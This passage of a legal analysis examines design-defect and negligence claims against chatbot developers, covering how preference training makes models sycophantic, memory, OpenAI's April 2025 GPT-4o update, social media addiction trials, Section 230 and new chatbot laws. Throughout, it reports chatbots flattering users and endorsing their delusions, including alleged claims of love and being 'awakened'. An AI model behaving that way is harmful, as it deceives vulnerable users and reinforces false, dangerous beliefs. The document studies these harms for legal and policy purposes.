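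Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable replies into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters choose the agreeable reply in 55 pairs out of 100, the usual mathematical model gives that reply a score about 0.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). Training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(0.2/β), where β sets the strength of a penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree about 88 percent of the time.

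A developer can weaken this effect by raising β, hiring raters who check facts, or adding a separate score that penalises flattery. Each of these changes also affects how the model answers people without delusions.

### Memory and a humanlike manner

A chatbot's agreement does more harm when a user mistakes it for independent evidence. For example, a man might think there is a 10 percent chance that his neighbour is spying on him. He asks three friends, who have each looked into it separately and are four times as likely to say yes if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If all three say yes, he should raise his estimate to about 88 percent. A chatbot that would say yes either way gives him no evidence, so his estimate should stay at 10 percent. If he gives its answer as much weight as the three friends' answers combined, he will be about 88 percent sure of something that is probably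 false.

A chatbot's humanlike manner makes that mistake easier to make, because the agreement seems to come from another mind. The Adams complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that it loved him and that he had "awakened" it. The petition in the coordinated cases, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), similarly attributes harm to a combination of humanlike empathy, stored personal details, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy".

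In a 2026 computer simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Real people may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that a warning label would protect users as well as a change to the model would.

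Memory adds to the effect because a suspicion the chatbot endorsed in one conversation can come back as background in a later one. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, from Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, says that memory and sycophancy together deepened his psychosis. In April 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory for paying users, so that the chatbot could draw on all their past conversations as well as a list of saved facts.

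Some experimental evidence supports this claim. In work presented at a 2026 conference, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people, then tested five models with and without that history. A stored profile of the user tended to increase agreement most, by 45 percent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the effect varied between models. The participants were ordinary users, so the study does not show how memory affects someone with psychosis.

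A plaintiff could propose turning off memory as a simpler alternative to retraining the model. ChatGPT already let users turn memory off, so OpenAI could have done so itself when a conversation showed signs of delusion. The chatbot would then lose useful context, including earlier warning signs, unless the safety system kept its own record.

### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the new version endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

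The company's account of the episode, published on 2 May, is unusually helpful to plaintiffs. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Its pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It also said the chatbot's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

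The previous version at first seems a perfect alternative design because it had already served hundreds of millions of people and OpenAI switched back to it in a day. A user injured during those few days in April would have a strong argument that it was a reasonable alternative.

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update helps the Soelberg estates much less. Soelberg's conversations went on for months, and for most of that time he was using either the version before the update or the one OpenAI restored. If the estates call the restored GPT-4o the safe design, OpenAI can reply that Soelberg had it for the last three months of his life. The Raines have a similar problem, since Adam died two weeks before the update.

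The episode is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew and could control. By early May, three months before the deaths in Greenwich, OpenAI had told the public that training on user approval could make ChatGPT sycophantic and that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns. This helps to prove negligence. The episode also shows that the company could make the model more or less agreeable by changing how it scored replies. Rule 407 should not keep this evidence out, because OpenAI reversed the update before the deaths.

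The estates could instead propose the ChatGPT of early 2024, before GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents plaintiffs in related suits, says earlier versions lacked persistent memory, humanlike empathy cues and sycophantic responses. The claim about sycophancy seems too strong, because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in GPT-4 and the four other assistants they tested in 2023. The older models were also slower and more expensive to run, which OpenAI would count as lost usefulness.

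A more specific alternative design would be to restore an old instruction. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes the Adams estate's allegation that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to "reject users' false premises". Restoring one rule would be cheap and easy for a jury to understand. But OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 already barred the model from being sycophantic, and it often was anyway. The estate would need tests showing that the old instruction changed the model's behaviour in long conversations about delusions.

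### Experiments on flattery and delusion

Researchers have shown fairly clearly that sycophancy affects ordinary users' judgement. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to challenge them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again.

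Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and participants enjoyed them more than conversations with a chatbot that disagreed.

Believing that one's mother is a spy is very different from disagreeing with a flatmate. Researchers could not ethically assign people with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, so they have used scripted or simulated users instead. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues ran each of eight models through 16 conversations of 12 turns, in which a user's delusion gradually grew. They scored replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it, and the average was 0.91. The models offered a safety message, such as a suggestion to seek help, in about 37 percent of the turns that called for one,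 and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations.

The most useful comparison for these suits is a 2026 study by Luke Nicholls and colleagues. They gave five models the same record of an escalating delusion, cut off at three lengths, and people rated the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the record grew. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did well, and intervened more firmly when the record was longer. This is good evidence that a long conversation need not make a model's replies worse. However, the two safer models came out after Soelberg's death, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have built by then.

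OpenAI's own scores also improved, but unevenly. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 percent and the main August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 5.2 percent. But in difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, only 27 percent of the same August model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 92 percent for the October version. On a later test of the same kind, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5 percent, up from 88.3 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant.

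A model can flatter users much less in general and still answer a delusional user badly. A plaintiff who proposes "less sycophancy" could end up proposing the August model, which might not have helped Soelberg much. The better proposal is to train the model specifically on conversations about delusions, and OpenAI's October results are evidence of what that can achieve.

OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the deaths, so Rule 407 would normally keep evidence of it out of Lyons's federal case. California's exception for strict liability would let the Adams estate use it.

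### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested that the new model was cold. Some described the old one as a friend, or as the only place they could talk about illness or grief. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and Altman promised to bring back some of its personality in later versions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, again over protests, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

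The 0.1 percent figure suggests that most people were content without GPT-4o, but it understates demand because free users could not choose that model. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 percent is also several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI can argue that users' attachment to GPT-4o is a benefit that a less agreeable model would destroy. A risk-utility test counts what users enjoy, as the Adamo ruling on cigarettes illustrates. A lonely person who felt better after talking to GPT-4o received something of value, even if an engineer thinks the replies were too agreeable.

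The plaintiffs will answer that users' attachment to GPT-4o is itself the injury. They allege that it made users dependent by telling them what they wanted to hear, and a dependent user will object to losing it. The experiments partly support this argument. If people prefer a chatbot that makes their judgement worse, their preference is a poor measure of how much it benefits them.

Each side is only partly right about GPT-4o's manner. Warmth benefits most people, and a jury should count that benefit. But nobody benefits when a chatbot confirms a user's false belief that their mother is an enemy, however kindly it does so. The dispute is then about whether a developer can keep the warmth while preventing the chatbot from confirming such beliefs.

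Making a warm chatbot less agreeable is harder than it sounds. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher at Oxford trained five models to be warmer, which raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse false beliefs, especially when a user sounded sad. But the researchers trained for warmth without also rewarding accuracy, so they did not show that the two must conflict. When Cheng and colleagues made a sycophantic chatbot's tone more neutral, its effect on people's judgement hardly changed, which suggests that the damage comes from the endorsement rather than the friendliness. OpenAI has since let users choose a warmer style, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that a warm model has to agree with delusions.

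### Why this alternative is harder to prove

Every chatbot agrees with its users some of the time, unlike a saw guard, which is either present or absent. An expert who says GPT-4o agreed too much therefore has to say how much would have been acceptable. Zero would be the wrong target, because a woman who says her former partner is tracking her phone may well be right, and a model trained to doubt her could put her in danger. A jury can't determine from OpenAI's scores whether the limit should be 14 percent, 5 percent or some other figure.

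The change would also affect every conversation, including those about recipes, essays and bereavement. Robin Feldman, a law professor interviewed in the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against a fix's effect on the product. A helpline link has a tiny effect, but if the fix is a retrained model, the company can look for lost benefits among hundreds of millions of users, and the plaintiff needs evidence from an equally wide range of conversations to respond. That burden would be heavier in Texas than in California.

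Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to see the difficulty. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises the safer alternatives that the family of Zane Shamblin, a young man, proposed in a related suit over his death: ending or refusing conversations about self-harm, stronger crisis escalation, and guardrails that OpenAI used elsewhere. The plaintiffs' lawyers also complain at length about sycophancy, but the examples in that summary are all features a company can add.

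Making a chatbot less agreeable also affects expression more directly than any of those additions, so a First Amendment defence is more likely to succeed against a claim based on this change. Causation would also be harder to prove. According to the Adams complaint, Soelberg was already unstable when he began using GPT-4o, and OpenAI can argue that he would have found confirmation in anything he read. Replaying his conversations with another model could show where it would have challenged him, but not whether he would have listened.

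The consumer-expectations test avoids some of this, because jurors do not have to decide how agreeable a chatbot should be. Lyons alleges in the complaint that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and endanger the user's family. Jurors could probably agree with that without hearing about reward models, though OpenAI would argue that the product is too complex for the test.

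Edelson PC, the firm representing Adams's estate, lists negligent entrustment as the first claim in a different client's case, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). That theory normally covers someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be unfit. The claim therefore depends on what OpenAI knew about a particular user, and the plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design for the model.

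The design the Soelberg estates could most easily prove is probably one that responds to a definite event rather than a matter of degree. A classifier would look for signs of delusion across a user's conversations. When it found them, the app would stop using stored memories and pass the conversation to a model trained to question false beliefs gently. Other users would keep the same chatbot. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would soon switch models for users in acute distress, so the estates would mainly have to show that it could have done the same for delusions a few months earlier.

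## The social media trials: how judges and juries weigh design features

No jury has decided whether a chatbot company should have built any of the safeguards that plaintiffs propose. The closest cases to reach a verdict concern social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta (the owner of Instagram and Facebook) and Google (the owner of YouTube) negligent in designing apps that a young woman said had addicted her as a child. Thousands of similar suits are pending, some in California's state courts and some before a federal judge in Oakland. In late 2023 the judges overseeing the two groups let them continue, but on quite different grounds.

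### The Los Angeles ruling of October 2023

The California state court (2023) handling the Los Angeles suits dismissed the product liability claims on 13 October but kept a claim for ordinary negligence. Judge Carolyn Kuhl wrote the 89-page order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023).

In their shared complaint, the plaintiffs listed 22 alternative designs that they called "cost effective" and "reasonably feasible", including stricter age checks, parental controls, time limits, night-time blocks and a feed that ends. Kuhl did not consider whether any of them would have worked, because she thought that neither of California's defect tests suited a social media app. Both tests are meant for a fixed product with a known purpose, such as a lawn mower, which everyone expects to cut grass without injuring their feet. But a grandmother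 may open Instagram to see her grandchildren, a business to find customers and a child to watch puppies, and the app adjusts to each of them. Kuhl concluded that jurors would have no ordinary expectation to apply and no agreed benefits to weigh against the risks.

That argument seems too broad, since juries weigh the risks of pickup trucks even though farmers, commuters and campers all want different things from them. Her other main reason is more persuasive. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies deliberately tuned their apps to keep children watching, knowing this could harm them, which is a complaint about conduct and so fits negligence.

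California requires everyone to use ordinary care in managing their property. Kuhl relied on a case about a scooter rental company that could track its badly parked scooters but left one where a pedestrian tripped over it at dusk. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the social media companies had even better warning than the scooter company, because they had learned of the danger to minors from their own research.

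Losing strict liability still hurt the plaintiffs, because they could not use the rule from *Barker* that makes a company justify its design and would have to prove carelessness themselves.

### Section 230 and the speed filter

Both judges also had to consider Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It says that no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A federal court in California applies this protection only if the defendant runs such a service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and the information came from someone else.

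The leading case on design is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The parents of two boys who died in a crash above that speed sued Snap for negligent design. One of the boys had opened the filter shortly before the car left the road. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the company had made the filter itself and could have removed it without changing anything users posted.

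The court in *Lemmon* defined where Section 230 immunity ends, though the ruling is often described as a design exception. A plaintiff can sue over a feature if the company could have made it safer without editing, removing or monitoring other people's posts.

### The federal court's feature-by-feature approach

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that principle in her 14 November *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2023). She considered the alleged defects one at a time, rejecting both the companies' request to dismiss every product claim and the plaintiffs' request to keep them all.

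| Alleged defect | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks, parental controls and alerts to parents | Claim continues | The company can improve them without changing what users post |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Claim continues | Users choose to see less, and the company can still publish as much |
| Filters that alter a user's face | Claim continues | They may harm a child who never posts the picture |
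| No default time limits or night-time blocks | Section 230 bars the claim | The company would have to publish less of what users post |
| Endless feeds and algorithms that maximise use | Section 230 bars the claim | Deciding what to show, and when, is part of publishing |
| Timing of notifications about the company's own awards | The First Amendment bars the claim | The awards are the company's own speech |

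For the surviving claims, she then asked whether each feature resembled something tangible. She compared parental controls to child-resistant medicine bottles and time limits to ordinary timers. Her order is inconsistent about default time limits. Its Section 230 analysis bars the claim based on them, but later parts list that claim as surviving and treat the limits as a product feature.

Kuhl took a narrower view of Section 230. She thought continuous scrolling and late-night notifications could harm a child whatever the posts contained. State procedure also helped the plaintiffs. A California judge cannot use this kind of motion to remove part of a claim, so one valid theory of negligence was enough for the whole claim to proceed. As a result, the Los Angeles jury heard about endless feeds, which Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out as a basis for product claims.

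In *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, Goldman (2024) disagrees with both rulings and doubts that they will survive on appeal. Kuhl's ruling is probably more vulnerable on appeal, because it is hard to describe an endless feed without mentioning the posts in it.

### The Los Angeles trial

The first plaintiff to reach a verdict was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She testified that she became hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that by 13 she had depression and body dysmorphic disorder and was harming herself, according to Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user*. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, but both settled before trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction case*.

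Her case centred on features such as autoplay and endless feeds, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*. Her expert witnesses included Anna Lembke, a Stanford addiction psychiatrist. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, defended their existing safeguards for young users. Mosseri accepted that people could use Instagram too much but distinguished this from clinical addiction.

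The companies concentrated on causation. Meta's lawyers pointed to K.G.M.'s difficult home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers said she had watched its short videos, the part of the service with an endless feed, for only about a minute a day on average. The judge told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

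After nearly seven weeks of trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found for K.G.M. on 25 March. The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on each company's verdict form, TPI Media Group reports. They found that each company had negligently designed and operated its platform, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that each had failed to give adequate warnings. The vote on the negligence questions was 10 to 2, according to the Daily Journal, and a California civil verdict needs nine of the 12 jurors.

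The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the jury also found the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed it to add punitive damages. The punitive damages were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing the total award to $6 million.

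One juror said afterwards, "We wanted them to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta could easily pay its share, but if 2,000 similar plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

On 9 June, Kuhl's court refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) or order a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

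The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August, a judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to change how young people can use its platforms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

### Whether the jury needed an alternative design

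The Los Angeles jury did not have to find that a reasonable alternative design existed. Kuhl had dismissed every product liability claim in 2023, including the one for negligent product design. That left the general question of whether the companies had used reasonable care. Evidence of a safer design helps show carelessness, but California does not require it for a negligence claim.

Jurors still had to make a rough comparison, since those who found the companies' negligence a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm must have believed she would have been better off if the companies had been more careful. But the reported findings don't identify which feature hurt her or which of the 22 alternatives would have helped.

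The verdict is therefore weak support for a plaintiff in Texas, who must prove a safer alternative even in a negligence case. It is much more encouraging for a chatbot plaintiff in California who has to fall back on negligence, because that plaintiff could make almost the same argument K.G.M. did.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial before Gonzalez Rogers in August 2026. They alleged that the company had misled the public about risks to children and collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The two sides settled days after opening arguments (Ruwitch (2026), *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

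Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted, on 26 August. Massachusetts Attorney General's office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) values the deal at $17.1 billion. Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American (2026) reports. Within six months, according to PPC Land (2026), the company must change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers:

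- the apps will lock after two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit
- they will also lock overnight by default
- they will hide counts of likes by default
- notifications will be silent during school hours
- teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised

In the Section 230 part of her 2023 order, Gonzalez Rogers said that the plaintiffs could not demand the first two changes. A company can agree to changes that a court could not impose on it, so the settlement is poor evidence of what the law requires.

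The settlement is better evidence of feasibility, because Meta agreed to build a lock that teenagers cannot dismiss into two of the world's largest apps within six months. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts the use of settlements to prove a disputed claim, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI would do better to show jurors the feature than the agreement. Most federal courts apply Rule 407 only to the defendant's own improvements, so it should not exclude evidence of a change that Meta made.

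A chatbot company could also cite the settlement in its defence, to argue that limits send teenagers elsewhere. Meta (2026) says the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, and Newsday reports that Meta has agreed to stronger default limits if its rivals sign on. But Meta accepted limits without waiting for its rivals. The settlement does not directly affect the suits by individuals and school districts, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC.

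### When the company's own model writes the words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, such as a user's Instagram post. It should be a much weaker defence for a chatbot company, because the chatbot's replies come from a model that the company trained.

An older case about a website for finding flatmates shows how courts draw this line. The site required users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and whether they had children, and gave them a blank box for comments. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site for what users wrote in the box but not for the questions, which the site had written itself. A chatbot's replies are more like the site's questions than its users' comments. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 may not protect text an AI system generates.

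A company can reply that its model only recombines what other people have written. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when the chatbot writes to a particular teenager about his plans. OpenAI has nevertheless raised Section 230 in its defence against the Raines.

If the defence fails in a chatbot case such as the Raines', the plaintiffs' lawyers could read ChatGPT's messages to the jury, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that the design harmed her without relying on anything she saw.

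But the First Amendment defence is stronger when the words are the company's own. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat's notifications about awards, because Snap had written them, but that the First Amendment did, because the plaintiffs wanted Snap to change when and how much it spoke. OpenAI could make the same argument against a session limit, which would make ChatGPT send fewer messages. On her reasoning, plaintiffs would be safer proposing a limit that users set for themselves. The defence applies only if a model's output is speech, which Judge Conway was not prepared to accept in Garcia's case.

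Earlier rulings weigh against claims about the words themselves. In 2022 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a suit over a girl who died by suicide after watching a Netflix series that involved suicide, because the family would have had no claim without the show's content. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that song lyrics had incited a listener to suicide, because the singer had addressed the public at large and had not aimed the song at causing anyone's imminent death.

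The comparison with a record is weak because a chatbot writes to one person, who may have just described how they feel. Plaintiffs can also cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to reach him caused a motorist's death. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and said that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it. Kuhl relied on that case in allowing the negligence claim. *Weirum* is a closer match for a chatbot that allegedly urged a user to act than for one that only supplied information.

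### A full record and a changing product

Chatbot plaintiffs should find it easier to show what happened. K.G.M. had to connect her illness to years of scrolling through several apps. A chatbot company can normally produce both sides of every conversation, unless the user has deleted it, and an expert can replay the conversation with a different model. The injury is often a single event on a known date, so a jury can see which messages came just before it. The same record can help the defence, as YouTube's viewing figures did, by showing that a person used the product very little or was already ill.

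Kuhl's objection that an app is not a fixed product applies even more strongly to chatbots. Two people who type the same question may get different answers, and people use ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes than Instagram. The best reply is that jurors can use test scores like those OpenAI publishes to weigh a model's rate of dangerous answers against its benefits.

Judge Schulman, who is hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases, does not have to follow Kuhl, since both are trial judges. If he did, the families would lose strict liability and its advantages in California, but they would still have the kind of claim that K.G.M. won.

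They might also persuade him to separate the app from the model. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman went blind after taking a medicine whose printed leaflet lacked the most serious warning because pharmacy software had shortened the text. A California appeals court let her argue that the software, rather than the information it printed, was the defective product. Kuhl distinguished the case because the shortening feature was simple and worked the same way for everybody. An age check or a lock that closes the chat after two hours also fits that description, unlike a model's changing replies.

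## The AI LEAD Act, state chatbot laws and the EU directive

Judges Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers had to apply law that courts had developed for physical products, such as lawn mowers and medicine bottles, to social media. Legislatures can write new rules instead, and for AI they have tried three approaches. A bill in the US Senate would classify AI systems as products and put the reasonable alternative design test into federal law. California and New York require certain chatbots to have specific safeguards. The European Union has extended its product liability law to software, which is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

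The same hypothetical case can be analyzed under the AI LEAD Act, state chatbot laws and the EU directive. In August 2027 a 15-year-old tells a chatbot several times in a week that he is thinking about suicide. The company knows his age. The chatbot replies kindly but never mentions a crisis service, and he is later badly injured in a suicide attempt.

### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court. It treats every AI system as a product, so plaintiffs would not have to argue that point, as in *Garcia*. Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and even "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not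 avoid liability by saying that nobody had planned what the chatbot did.

For design defects, the bill copies the wording of section 2(b) almost exactly. The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. The only express exception is for a "manifestly unreasonable" design. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that phrase. Courts could use the Restatement's explanation, under which the exception probably would not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

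A larger question, which Congress could settle with one sentence, is whether strict liability claims under the bill require an alternative design. The bill treats negligence and strict liability separately and ties the alternative design requirement to negligence. Yet it describes the claims that need an alternative as claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is its wording for strict liability. A plaintiff could argue that strict liability requires no alternative. A company would answer that the requirement covers "any liability action" over a defective design, and that it would be pointless if plaintiffs could avoid it by suing under strict liability instead.

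Several other provisions favour plaintiffs. Terms of service could not waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability. People would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and for minors that period would not start until they turned 18. A court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. This inference would be much easier to draw when a bottle explodes than when a user attempts suicide, because a suicide attempt can have many causes.

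The AI LEAD Act's test would be harder for a California plaintiff to meet than the state's own test, which requires the company to justify its design. But the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections, so a California family could probably bring claims under both. The bill would help plaintiffs most in states whose courts have not accepted that software is a product.

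The National Law Review raises a fairness objection, because the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed this kind of retroactive liability, as in 1976, when it upheld a law that made coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. The alternative design test also reduces the unfairness, since liability under it depends on what was feasible when the developer released the product. The objection is stronger against the bill's wide definition of harm, which includes reputational injury and emotional distress that a company may not have expected to pay for.

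The bill also contains a finding that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech". Congress cannot settle a First Amendment dispute with a finding, so a developer could still argue that a proposed design would change the content of its model's output.

The bill does not appear to have left the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it only as introduced, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Another proposal may replace it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

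### Safeguards named in state law

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), leaves much less for a jury to decide. Since January 2026, it has applied to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT is probably covered, since people use it for company as well as for work.

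A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under that protocol, the chatbot must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break
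- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material

From July 2027 the company must also report each year how many crisis referrals it issued, which could give plaintiffs useful figures.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because of the potential damages. The minimum award depends on how courts count violations. If a chatbot failed to give a referral after each of 200 messages, the minimum could be $200,000, or only $1,000 if the court counts the missing protocol as a single violation. Actual losses from a serious injury would normally exceed either figure.

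New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, is similar but gives injured users no right to sue. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The chatbot must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalties, up to $15,000 a day, go to a suicide prevention fund.

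The New York definition is also narrower. An "AI companion" must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A company whose chatbot never asks unprompted emotional questions could argue that the law does not apply to it.

Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243, while the state's psychiatrists' association supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*. When lawmakers list required safeguards, they can choose one that does little. The three-hour reminder is a good example, since reminders have done little to reduce use of other apps. The crisis referral is easier to defend because it costs almost nothing and gives a company a clear minimum to meet.

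### The 2026 laws for minors

California has already rewritten part of SB 243 through SB 1119, called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day for users under 18. Memory of past conversations and push notifications must also be off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks or using "excessive praise or flattery". Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

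*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. That should help plaintiffs show that the safeguards were feasible, at least for injuries after the law was drafted, because a company that has endorsed a list of safeguards can hardly say they are impossible to build.

Under the text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child an easy way to reach a crisis helpline. A button that calls the 988 line would satisfy the second option. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text lets them provide the helpline instead. A company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has notified a parent or knows of a death or serious self-harm connected with them.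 That would preserve the record an expert needs to replay the conversation with another model.

SB 1119 removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when California laws normally take effect, but most of the replacements begin six months later. During those six months, California companies seem to have no statutory duty to remind minors to take breaks, although the crisis protocol still applies to everyone.

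A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the main safeguards can sue under the new law, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The law does not clearly cover the loss a bereaved parent suffers, so that parent would probably bring an ordinary wrongful death claim and cite the breach as evidence. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

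New York's newer, broader law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors in almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human, facilitating suicide, and "flattery or sycophancy". The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, and the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law again gives families no right of their own to sue.

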